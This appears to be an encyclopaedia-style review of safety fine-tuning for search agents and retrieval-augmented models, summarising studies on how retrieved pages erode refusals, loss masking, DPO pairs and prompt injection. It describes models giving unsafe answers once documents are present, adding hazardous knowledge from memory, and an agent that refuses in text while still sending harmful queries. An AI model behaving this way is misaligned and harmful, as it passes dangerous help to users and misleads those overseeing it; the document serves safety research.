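# Safety fine-tuning data with hazardous material in search results and tool outputs

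## What does such a training example look like?

In safety fine-tuning, developers train a language model on worked examples of what to help with and what to withhold. In most of these examples the danger is in the user's request, as when someone asks for a weapon recipe and the model learns to decline. In a much smaller body of data, the danger is in what a search engine, browser or other tool returns, and the request itself may be harmless. Each example of this kind shows the model a hazardous passage, meaning text in a retrieved page or tool output that would give real help towards serious harm if the model passed it on, followed by an answer to give. Interest in such data comes largely from findings like that of *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025), that the same models give harmful answers more often with a search tool than without one.

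### Retrieval, search agents and tools

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for documents that match the user's question and adds them to the model's context, the text available to the model as it writes. The usual motive is accuracy. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) lists up-to-date facts and fewer invented ones among the benefits, all without retraining the model.

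In plain RAG the lookup happens once, and the model has no part in it. A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and may search again before it answers. In the notation of Zhan and colleagues, the model produces at step $t$ some reasoning $r_t$ and a query $q_t$, the retriever returns a set of passages $D_t$, and those passages join the context for the next step. After $T-1$ rounds of this the model writes a final answer $o$. The full record of the session, or trajectory, is then

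$$y = \big((r_1, q_1, D_1), \ldots, (r_{T-1}, q_{T-1}, D_{T-1}),\; o\big).$$

The model wrote everything in that record except the $D$ terms, and the training method depends on that division.

Search is one of many tools a model can use. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. A tool call is an assistant message addressed to a named program. The program runs, and its response, the tool output, becomes the content of a new message with the tool role. The model then continues the conversation.

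Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes an input and a target response, and adjusts the model to make that response more probable. Refusal training is SFT in which the target response is a refusal. In *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained on triples of an ordinary instruction (such as a request for a summary), a malicious document, and a refusal. Preference training takes a better and a worse response to the same input, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

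### One example, field by field

Suppose a local historian asks a search assistant why a fertiliser depot exploded decades ago and which storage rules changed afterwards. This case is invented, but it has the fields a real dataset would contain.

The system message comes first and describes the assistant's job, names the tools and sets the format for using them. In Zhan and colleagues' version, the model has to write its query between two markers, the results come back between another pair, and there is a cap on the number of searches (three in their experiments). Their message contains no safety rule. A dataset builder could add one, but the model might then learn to be careful only when the rule is present.

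The user request is the historian's question, a sentence or two long, with nothing alarming in it. The model then makes a tool call with a short query containing the town's name and the words "explosion", "inquiry" and "storage regulations". Because the model writes the query, the example can also teach it how to write queries.

Then comes the tool output, with five results:

- a newspaper report of the accident
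- a summary of the official inquiry
- a regulator's guidance on storage
- an encyclopaedia entry
- a forum post that matches the query because it concerns the same material, but that explains, in enough detail to act on, how to turn that material into a weapon

Nothing in the output marks the forum post as different from the rest. The builder may well label it in the dataset's records, but the model never sees that label and has to recognise the post from its content.

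The last part of the example is the target response, which here could use the other four results to give the cause of the accident and the change in the rules, while leaving out the weapon directions. Researchers disagree about which kind of response to teach. Fu and colleagues chose refusals, while Zhan and colleagues reward safe answers that still offer some help.

The format around the search results also varies. In Zhan and colleagues' single-lookup baseline, the documents follow the user's instruction in the same prompt, while their search agent receives results between markers in the middle of its own reasoning. An assistant that follows the OpenAI pattern receives them as a separate message with its own role. The same forum post could reach a model in any of these formats, and a dataset that uses only one gives the model no examples of the others.

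### What the loss covers

Training needs a number to push down, the loss. Write the whole example as a sequence of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ (a token is a word or a piece of one), and let $m_t$ be 1 if token $t$ belongs to the target response and 0 otherwise. The masked SFT loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t \,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to the next token. A target token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training works hardest on the words of the target that the model found least likely. For a search agent, $m_t$ is usually 1 on its reasoning and queries as well. *WebDancer* (2025), which trains a web-searching agent, uses this loss divided by the number of tokens that count.

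Loss masking means setting $m_t$ to 0 on chosen tokens, here those of the tool output. The sum then has no term for predicting the words of the forum post, so the model isn't trained to write them. But the post stays in the context, and every later token is still conditioned on it. If the correct answer uses four results and leaves out part of the fifth, the model can make that answer probable only by representing the forum post well enough to tell it from the others. Without the mask, the sum would also include the log-probability of each step of the weapon directions, and training would raise all of these probabilities.

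*Search-R1* (2025), which trains search agents by reinforcement learning (from rewards rather than example answers), introduced masking of retrieved text to keep training stable, not for safety. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) explains that a loss on retrieved tokens teaches the model to produce other people's documents instead of learning when and how to search. The gain in accuracy is modest where figures exist. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a model of about 3 billion parameters averaged 36.07 over seven question-answering sets with the mask and 34.53 without it, and its scores on two of the seven were identical. These comparisons measure accuracy and stability, not how much more readily a model trained without the mask would write dangerous text.

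In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued the pre-training of a 1-billion-parameter model on text that was about 5% Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. When they masked the loss on the toxic sentences, the model's internal states separated toxic from harmless comments better than after ordinary training on the same text, and the model wrote less toxic prose. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned on facts about invented authors and masked only those authors' names. The model trained with masking used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training. It got 20.8% of the answers fully right, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training and 3.5% for the model before fine-tuning.

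The second result also shows that a mask protects only the tokens it covers. The masked names mostly stayed out of the answers, but the model learned the unmasked facts beside them. If the target response in the depot example paraphrased the forum post, even to warn against it, the paraphrase would be included in the loss and the model would learn to write it. *R-Search* (2025) does this deliberately with harmless material. It masks the retrieved documents but keeps the evidence that the model restates from them in the loss, so that the model learns to use what it finds. This is sensible for question answering, but with a hazardous page it would train the model to restate the material that the mask was meant to keep out of training.

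The loss mask also doesn't train the model to withhold hazardous material. A model can copy a passage from its context without having been trained to produce it, and it keeps whatever it learned about explosives in pre-training. The mask only keeps the example from training the model to reproduce the hazardous text, so the target response has to demonstrate restraint.

This account may also be incomplete. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports an experiment on a special marker token placed throughout a training corpus. Masking the loss on that one token made the model markedly safer than an otherwise identical model without the mask, and the paper describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

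A loss mask can also cover the model's own turns. *Traverse* (Ma, Aster and colleagues, 2026) sets the mask to 0 on all system, user and tool messages, and on any assistant turn that its filters flag as a mistake. The mistake stays in the context, so the model learns to recover from it without learning to make it. An ill-judged search query in a safety trajectory could be masked in the same way.

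DPO reaches a similar result by another route. Let $x$ be everything before the final answer, tool output included, with $y_w$ the better response and $y_l$ the worse one. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model comes to favour $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly than it did at the start. The forum post appears only inside $x$, so it never counts as something to write. But the worse response in this setting is an answer that passes the directions on, and somebody, or some model, has to produce it.

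### Hazardous content and prompt injection

Much of the work on dangerous tool outputs concerns a different problem, prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document or tool output to make the model do something its user did not ask for. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the typical case, where the operator asks a legitimate question and the retrieved text contains instructions for the agent to reveal data or change its objective.

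The forum post may be full of imperatives, but they address a human reader who wants to build something and don't try to change the assistant's task. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) uses separate yes-or-no tests for injection and harmful content. The injection test is whether a text tries to override or redirect the original task, and the harmful-content test is whether it contains substantive information or assistance that enables harmful behaviour. The second test is meant for model responses, but it fits a web page just as well. Under these tests, the forum post counts only as harmful content, while a hidden line that orders the assistant to recommend a particular hotel counts only as injection. A single page can contain both.

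It might seem that a model which properly distrusts tool outputs would be safe from either. But the distrust in question concerns obedience. OpenAI gives tool messages no authority, so that by default the model should ignore instructions inside them. A model could keep that rule perfectly and still quote the weapon directions to the historian, because the historian asked for information and the post supplies some. (The same document forbids help with weapons, so the answer would still be wrong, though for another reason.)

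In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) build DPO pairs to train models against prompt injection. They take an instruction with its accompanying data and insert an unrelated instruction into the data. In one example, the user wants a recipe for a named dish, the data contain "omelette", and the inserted text asks about the origins of yoga. The better response is the model's own answer to the user's instruction with the clean data, and the worse response answers the inserted question. By design, the inserted instructions never ask for anything a model might refuse.

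If the depot question went through the same procedure, the better response would be whatever the model writes from its five results, including the forum post. No pair would compare an answer that includes the weapon directions with one that leaves them out. If anything, the model would practice treating text that is not an instruction as material to use. Similarly, examples about leaving out dangerous directions don't teach the model what to do with a polite line asking it to forward an email. Some carry-over is still possible. Chen and colleagues found that training on generic instructions also protected agents that call tools, but in both settings the protection was against injection.

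### Four cases

What a model can learn from an example depends mostly on whether the request is harmful or legitimate and whether the retrieved text includes a hazardous passage.

| | Some retrieved text is hazardous | All retrieved text is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | A user asks how to build the weapon, and a result explains it | The same user gets only accident reports, or pages on something else |
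| **Legitimate request** | The historian's search returns the forum post | The historian's search returns only the other four results |

A model given a harmful request and a hazardous page may refuse because of the request alone, so a refusal is weak evidence that it took the page into account. Indira Saravanan and Fraser build examples of this kind from Wikipedia, pairing each harmful question with an article that contains the answer. They also pair the same questions with articles on the topic that lack the answer, and with random safe articles. In these harmless pairings, a model may decline simply because the documents do not help, which they argue is inability and should not count as safety.

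In the case of a legitimate request with a hazardous page, the request gives no warning. The triples of Fu and colleagues fit this case with a qualification. The document arrives with the task, and the threat they have in mind is an attacker who supplies something like a hacking manual and asks for a summary, so "legitimate" describes the wording of the request better than it describes the person. *SafeSearch* (2025), which is separate from the work of the same name by Zhan and colleagues, generates tests in which search agents encounter unreliable results while helping ordinary users, such as a new mother looking into remedies for an infant's poor sleep. The user is innocent, but the danger is that she believes something false, which is different from the danger of the forum post.

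A model trained only on refusals may start to decline ordinary work, a fault known as over-refusal. The legitimate request with harmless results is included to prevent this, and Fu and colleagues mix in harmless examples for the same reason.

The table's columns are harder to separate than they look. The answers to Indira Saravanan and Fraser's harmful questions all come from a public encyclopaedia. An article on a military explosive is background reading for the historian, but it gives someone who wants to attack a vehicle the answer they were missing. A builder who labels passages without looking at the request will put some of them in the wrong column.

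## Why does safety training on user prompts not cover retrieved material?

A model that has learned to refuse a question about bomb-making may be less likely to refuse it when five encyclopaedia paragraphs are placed above it, even if those paragraphs contain nothing dangerous and the user's request and the model's parameters are unchanged. Several research groups have tested for this effect and found it in most models. They disagree about the cause, which determines what a training set has to contain.

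Ordinary refusal training raises $p_\theta(r \mid i, q)$, the probability of a refusal $r$ given a general instruction $i$ and a question $q$. With retrieval, the model instead receives an instruction $i'$ to answer from retrieved text $D$, so the probability of refusal becomes $p_\theta(r \mid i', D, q)$. If no training example contains a $D$, the loss does not directly constrain this second probability, though refusal may still carry over through generalisation.

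### The same questions, with and without documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions in three set-ups. Each model answered once from its own knowledge, once with five Wikipedia paragraphs and an instruction to use only those, and once with the same paragraphs and permission to add what it knew. A keyword search for the harmful question selected the paragraphs from about 20 million. A safety classifier evaluated the answers.

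Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers when they were given documents. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it failed rose from 7 to all 16. Letting the model use its own knowledge made almost no difference.

The obvious suspect is the documents, since even Wikipedia explains how some famous malware worked. So the researchers had two models judge every retrieved paragraph, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both judges flagged at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe by this rule. Splitting the answers by the label gives these rates of unsafe answers for seven of the models:

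| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents do far more damage per question than safe ones, but they are rare in this corpus. As a result, 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with documents that both judges had judged safe or on which they had split. Safe documents raised the rate of unsafe answers in nine of the eleven models. The exceptions were Zephyr and Gemma-7B. Zephyr's makers had removed its safety training, so it had little safe behavior left for the documents to weaken. Gemma-7B was poor at using documents. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the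 documents, it refused 22.2% of the time and got 42.5% right, while every other model refused less than 5% and got at least 63% right. Its low rate of unsafe answers is therefore partly due to its failure to find information in the documents.

The judges may have missed some hazardous text, because one dissenting judge is enough for a paragraph to be labelled safe, but they would have had to miss a lot to explain the whole effect. As a rough estimate, suppose that truly safe documents left Llama-3-8B at its original 0.3%, and that each missed set raised it to the 31.5% seen with flagged sets. About a quarter of the sets labelled safe would then have to be hazardous to produce 7.9%. An and colleagues checked a sample by hand and thought the rule worked well, so errors on that scale seem unlikely, though smaller ones could account for part of the effect.

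Two patterns appeared in the unsafe answers that came with safe documents. Sometimes the model used harmless facts for a harmful purpose. It turned a paragraph about police putting GPS trackers on cars into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit, and an explanation of why people deny climate change into a speech denying it. In other cases, the model added dangerous material from its own memory, even though it was told to use only the documents and had withheld that material when asked without them.

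Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, studied agents that decide for themselves whether to search. They tested five models with no retrieval, with a Wikipedia tool and with two kinds of web agent. On one of their two sets of harmful requests, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell from 86% to 57% with Wikipedia, and to 57% or 47% on the web, depending on the agent software. Qwen2.5-3B's fell from 90% to 62% with Wikipedia, and to 67% or 72% on the web. For comparison, they also tested versions of the open models with the internal mechanism for refusing removed. Llama-3.2-3B refused 58% of the same requests in that state, and 61% or 62% when intact with web access.

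However, a model can respond to a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. On the other set of harmful requests, Llama-3.2-3B's refusals dropped from 98% to 86% with Wikipedia, but its safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 out of 5. The model evidently replaced some refusals with harmless answers, which a developer might prefer. Safety scores still fell for all five models on both sets, so the models did become less safe, but by less than the refusal figures suggest.

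The agents also had instructions to search, fetch and summarise that the models without retrieval lacked, which confounds the comparison. Yu and colleagues list this as a possible mechanism, suggesting that the retrieved text may lead the model to treat its job as synthesis, or that the instruction to retrieve and answer may outweigh the safety rules. Adding a safety instruction to the agents' system message sometimes helped, but didn't reliably restore refusals. In one web agent it raised Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 61% to 82%, the same as without retrieval. In the Wikipedia agent it lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on the other set from 85% to 76%.

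Adversarial testing also suggests that the model behaves differently when it is given documents. An and colleagues optimised attack strings that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions without documents, but most of these strings stopped working once documents were present. Adding documents therefore exposed some failures and removed others, and testing the model without documents was a poor guide to both.

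### Hazardous text, related text and length

In these two studies, the search results always added text and were relevant to the harmful request, and they were sometimes hazardous. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separate these properties by pairing harmful questions with three kinds of article: those that contain the answer, those that only share the topic, and random ones. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models, with each kind of article and without any documents.

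One measure is accuracy, the share of responses that match the reference answer to the harmful question. High accuracy is bad because it means the model often answers harmful questions correctly.

| Model | No documents | Answer in documents | Same topic, no answer | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
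| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All five models gave harmful answers far more often when the answers were supplied than they could or would from memory. Poor reading does not explain why two of the models were safer. On harmless questions with the answer supplied, every model scored between 82% and 92%, and Phi-4, which gave the fewest harmful answers, scored highest.

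The researchers judged harm separately from accuracy, counting a response as unsafe when at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. The rates of unsafe responses were lower than the accuracy rates. A correct answer about a historical crime may be harmless, and the classifiers also missed some answers that arguably deserved a flag, such as detailed instructions described as educational. The classifiers' results also often differed. Even so, every model gave the most unsafe answers when the documents contained the answer, and the fewest when the documents were random.

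When the retrieved articles were on the right topic but did not contain the answer, the results differed by model. The rate of unsafe answers returned to roughly its usual level or fell below it for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, rose slightly from a very low level for Phi-4, and stayed well above its usual level for Qwen-2.5-7B. In one example, Qwen refused when asked without documents how to disperse a chemical agent. Given related articles, it wrote that they did not contain the information, then listed steps from its own knowledge. Given random articles, it wrote only that they did not contain the information.

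The accuracy table alone would not have shown this. Qwen's accuracy barely rose, from 15.9% with no documents to 17.3% with related ones, presumably because the steps it added were harmful but didn't match the specific answer in the reference. A benchmark that only checks whether a model repeats the hazardous passage will miss harmful content that the model generates itself.

On this evidence, hazardous text is the largest single cause, and related but harmless text matters for some models. An and colleagues found a stronger effect from harmless documents, which made nine of eleven models less safe. The difference may come partly from the models, since Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested different and mostly newer ones, and partly from the documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose related articles that lacked the answer, whereas a paragraph that a search engine ranks highly for a harmful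 question can contain useful fragments without counting as unsafe.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) more firmly favor relevance as the explanation in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They collected 1,405 real web pages for 320 harmful requests and had a model rate each page from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request, and again for stance, from arguing against the act to enabling it. They then gave eight open models a harmful request with an instruction to fetch a given page and answer from it. Another model scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

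The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 with a relevant page and 1.72 with an off-topic page. The off-topic condition used the same tool, format and instruction to answer from the content, so these cannot explain the rise with a relevant page unless the page's topic also contributed.

More surprisingly, pages that oppose the harmful act, such as warnings and safety notices, raised the average from 1.80 to 2.25. The researchers call this 25% increase the Safe Source Paradox. In one case, a page for fire wardens turned a refusal into a detailed threat, although the page covered only evacuation and incident reports. When the researchers traced the harmful details in such answers, they often could not find them on the page, and when they masked the words specific to the topic, the refusals returned. They think a relevant page activates related knowledge in the model, regardless of whether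 the page supports or opposes the harmful act.

The 25% figure is a rise in the mean score, not in the share of requests that succeeded. The rise was also very uneven. Scores rose by 0.70, 0.93 and 0.97 points for the three smaller Qwen models and by 0.20 on average for the other five, with Gemma-3-12B slightly down. Qwen was also the exception in the four-condition benchmark, so much of what looks like a general effect may be a weakness of one model family. Among closed models, scores rose by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. Warning pages also differ from recipe pages in ways other than stance, such as length and the authority of the site, which the experiment could not hold fixed.

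The page's stance also affected scores in an unexpected way. They rose from 2.25 with opposing pages to 2.73 with mildly opposing ones, were 2.71 at the next two levels, and reached 2.91 with pages that directly enable the act. The largest increase came where the pages stopped arguing strongly against the act, but one would expect it at the enabling end if hazardous detail were the main cause.

Context length is the least supported explanation. Yu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B with one document from one search, and then with up to ten documents in each of four rounds. The single document caused most of the drop in safety, and the rest added little. Improving the search results, which raised the share of relevant documents found from 16.8% to 49.7% on a test set, did not make the model less safe either. Researchers have found that models answer more harmful questions when the context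 is very long, and An and colleagues observed that unsafe answers increased with the number of documents. But the documents An and colleagues added were all relevant, so the amount of relevant text grew along with the length.

From this they concluded that the mere presence of retrieved text causes the damage, whatever the text contains. The results with random and off-topic pages contradict the claim that content doesn't matter. In their experiment, both the single document and the set of forty came from a search about the user's request.

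Length alone did no visible harm in these tests, but a small doubt remains because many of the refusals with random articles only cited a lack of information. Without documents, Phi-4 properly refused a question about causing deaths. Given the same question with articles about gardening, it replied that the documents didn't mention the subject. A model that responds this way may have become less likely to refuse on safety grounds without anybody noticing. The evidence is also limited to five short articles, while some systems now take in hundreds of pages.

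### Whether it matters how the page arrives

If tool use itself made models less careful, training examples with pasted documents would be the wrong kind. Nawal and colleagues tested this by giving the same models the same cached pages in two ways. The average score was 2.47 when the page was pasted into the prompt and 2.66 when the model fetched it with a tool, so most of the rise over 1.80 happened without any tool.

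The additional 0.19 is an average across models, of which five scored higher with the tool and three scored very slightly lower. One of those three, Llama-3.1-8B, ended 47% of its tool sessions with only a tool call, so its score is weak evidence of how it would have answered. To check whether the visible formatting was responsible, the researchers wrapped the pasted page in the markers of a tool output. Actually fetching the page still produced higher scores in eight of the nine models in that test.

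They then split the session in two. In the first turn the user asked only for the page, and in the second came the harmful request. The tool, the format and the page were the same as before, but the average fell to 2.44. It fell in seven of the eight models. Part of this, about a third by their estimate, seems to come from simply having an extra harmless turn. For the rest they propose a commitment bias: a model that has already acted on a harmful request by fetching something for it is less likely to refuse afterwards. They summarise the rise in harmfulness over the no-page baseline as

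$$\Delta H = \alpha + \beta B + \gamma s,$$

where $B$ is 1 if the model fetches the page in the same turn as the harmful request and 0 if it fetched it earlier, and $s$ runs from 0 for a page that opposes the act to 1 for a page that enables it. Their averages give $\beta = 0.22$ and $\gamma = 2.91 - 2.25 = 0.66$. For an opposing page fetched on request, the rise is $\alpha + \beta = 0.45$, which leaves about 0.23 for $\alpha$, the effect of a relevant page as such. The sum is only a description of averages (the flat stretch in the middle of the stance scale already breaks the straight line), but it gives a sense of proportion. For these models, the content of the page could matter about three times as much as the timing of the fetch.

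*SafeSearch*, by Zhan and colleagues, found that plain RAG, with documents placed in the prompt, was usually less safe than a search agent. Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 51.0% of one set of requests with plain RAG and to 27.3% as an agent. This seems to contradict Nawal and colleagues' finding, but the two are compatible because the setups differ. Nawal and colleagues told the model to fetch a particular page, so it always had one, while the agent in *SafeSearch* could choose not to search or could write a milder query than the user's request. Text may do slightly more harm when the model fetches it than when it is placed in the prompt, but giving the model some control over whether the text enters its context reduces harm.

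### What training for search skill does

That say over the search is exactly what further training changes. Developers who want a better search agent commonly use reinforcement learning on harmless trivia, with a reward for the right final answer. Zhan and colleagues trained agents in this way on 79,168 question-and-answer pairs and then gave them harmful requests. These are the harmful rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where PPO and GRPO are two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms and each row is a different set of requests:

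| Requests | No search | Plain RAG | Untrained agent | Agent after PPO | Agent after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming collection | 16.2% | 44.3% | 29.1% | 32.4% | 23.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% | 36.3% | 20.0% |
| WildTeaming | 81.7% | 87.3% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 78.8% |

WildTeaming consists of requests disguised by role-play and similar tricks, which worked so often without search that search could hardly make things worse. On the plainer requests, the PPO-trained agent was clearly less safe than both the original model and the untrained agent. Zhan and colleagues describe the increase as up to three times the base model's rate, but the largest ratio among their reported figures for a search-trained agent is about 2.5 (from 14.3% to 36.3%). A Mistral-based agent without any search training had a larger ratio of nearly six, though from a very low start (from 1.9%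 to 11.2%). The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly changed when it became an agent.

Training for search skill does not always make an agent less safe in ordinary use. The agent in the GRPO column was safer than the untrained agent on all three sets, although it was still less safe than the model without search on the two plainer sets.

Zhan and colleagues also found that, on the plain requests, harmful answers were rarest when an agent didn't search and most common when it had sent at least one unsafe query. After PPO training, the 7-billion-parameter agent searched more often, and more of its searches were unsafe. The link between searching and harmful answers is a correlation, and it would appear even if the searches had no effect, because a model already inclined to comply will tend to search for what the user wants.

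Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) examined the order of events more closely in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*. They trained Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to search, again on harmless questions. In normal use, the trained models refused harmful requests as strongly as the originals, with refusal scores within a point of each other. When asked about money laundering, for instance, the trained Qwen model declined and searched for the legal consequences. The trained Llama model, however, refused in its text but still sent a harmful query in 57.1% of cases with web search.

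When the search was made to begin before the model could refuse, the original models mostly still wrote cautious queries and soon stopped. The trained models sent one harmful query after another until they had an answer. The safety of their queries fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama compared with the originals, and the safety of their complete responses fell by up to 31.8%. When the same models searched after a refusal, their queries were considerably less harmful.

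The reward is a plausible reason. A query that closely repeats a trivia question tends to find the answer, so training strengthens the habit of repeating the question. Refusing before searching had kept the models from doing this with harmful requests. Yang and colleagues found support for this explanation in the models' internal activations, where they identified a direction that separates harmful queries from harmless ones. The trained models' activations lay about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as the original models' did. The direction also has a causal effect, since shifting activations along it by hand changed how safe the queries were.

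In these experiments GRPO reduced safety more than PPO did, the reverse of the *SafeSearch* result. One team measured the safety of final answers in ordinary use, while the other measured the safety of queries after a forced search, and an agent could do well on the first and badly on the second. Zhan and colleagues also reported that GRPO was unstable and that they used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have preserved some of its safe behavior. Neither result shows that one algorithm is safer in general.

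Yang and colleagues restored safety to its original level using only harmless training questions, by adding a penalty during search training whenever the activations behind a query leaned towards the harmful direction. Mixing in 8,000 harmful requests was no better. Some of the erosion can apparently be prevented without any hazardous examples. But they tested the repair with the same forced search that had revealed the problem, and the penalty acts only on the model's queries, so it doesn't teach the model which parts of a returned page to leave out.

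### What a dataset of hazardous passages would miss

Suppose a developer trained a model only on hazardous pages, and it learned to handle them safely every time. In An and colleagues' data, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of questions overall and to 7.9% of those with safe document sets, which made up 94.7% of all sets. Removing every failure that came with an unsafe set would therefore lower the overall rate to about 7.5%. The gain would be larger on the open web, where hazardous pages are presumably more common than on Wikipedia. But the training still wouldn't prevent failures that follow safe documents, such as when an agent reads a fire-safety notice and writes a threat.

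Filtering has the same limit. Zhan and colleagues removed documents judged unsafe before their PPO-trained 7-billion-parameter agent could read them, but its harmful rate on the red-teaming collection fell only from 32.4% to 31.7%. Nawal and colleagues found that a standard safety classifier flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled a harmful act. Shortening the pages also left some of the harm in place, because summaries and excerpts keep the on-topic content that caused it. The average harmfulness score was still 0.58 points above the level without retrieval when summaries replaced full pages, and 0.88 above when only the best-matching passages were sent.

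A harmful request therefore has to appear in the training data with several kinds of page: some that contain the answer, some that discuss the subject without it, and some that argue against the act. If every example that calls for restraint contains a visibly dangerous passage, the model might learn to treat a clean page as a sign that the request is fine. None of these studies tested for that, but An and colleagues suspect that models without this training may do something similar, taking relevant context as a sign that the topic raises no safety concern. Random pages are easy to add but less useful for training, since the models already decline when they find nothing to use.

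The case for such data is strongest for small open models. Nearly all the large effects were in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, while the best-defended closed models changed little. None of the models tested is a current flagship, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains in frontier models.

All of the main measurements also start from a harmful request, so they don't directly show what happens when a historian asks an innocent question and gets a weapon recipe among the results. Yu and colleagues ran 250 harmless prompts through a web agent and found no loss of safety (4.39 out of 5 without retrieval and 4.45 with it), but they did not plant anything dangerous in what the agent read. The nearest evidence comes from a classifier that Nawal and colleagues tested on pairs of a harmful request and a page. It intercepted 86.1% of the pairs, but only 35.0% when they kept the same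 pages and replaced the request with a neutral instruction to summarise. Its decisions had depended mostly on the user's request. A model whose safety training consists of user requests could easily have the same weakness.

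## What happened when models were trained to refuse harmful documents?

Researchers began training models to refuse harmful documents in 2024, using models that are now obsolete. They adapted a method from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) that dealt only with requests. For that paper, Bianchi's team took 2,000 hostile questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot. They used GPT-3.5 to turn them into instructions and write a safe response to each, usually a refusal. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public training set, and fine-tuned three models of 7 or 13 billion parameters on the mixture.

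Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made the models substantially safer. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. General ability hardly changed. The model scored 77.2% on a standard reading test without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. But the model with 2,000 safety examples gave needlessly cautious answers to more than half of 50 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few harmless questions of this kind.

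They also found that the form of the examples mattered. A model trained on questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with malicious instructions more often than one trained on the same material as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). If safety training transfers imperfectly from questions to instructions, there is little reason to expect it to transfer fully when the harmful material is in a long document instead of the request.

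### From requests to documents

Fu and colleagues kept the 20,000 Alpaca examples and the limit of 2,000 refusals, but moved the harmful content into a document that came with a harmless task. They collected 2,000 malicious documents averaging 703 tokens. Attacks had extracted some of these texts from language models, and human annotators had labelled others as harmful.

One test document is a numbered plan for breaking into a guarded site, followed by an instruction to summarise it in three sentences. Before the training, Llama 2 listed the stages of the plan. Afterwards, it refused, warned of criminal charges and offered advice on the user's own security.

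Llama 2 also wrote the refusals for the training set, with a system message that made it more cautious. Fu and colleagues wanted refusals that fit the particular document, so they didn't use a fixed sentence. Instead, they filtered the responses and kept only those that opened with a known refusal phrase. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out, in connection with testing, that a response can open with an apology, continue with "however" and then give the harmful content anyway. Such a response would pass Fu and colleagues' filter, and the model would learn to write all of it.

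There were five tasks:

- summarisation
- translation from English into Chinese
- sentiment analysis
- case conversion, which restores the capital letters in a lower-case text
- next-sentence prediction, in which the model writes the sentence that should follow

The test instructions were worded differently from the training instructions, and sometimes appeared in a different position relative to the document, so a model couldn't do well just by recognising a familiar prompt.

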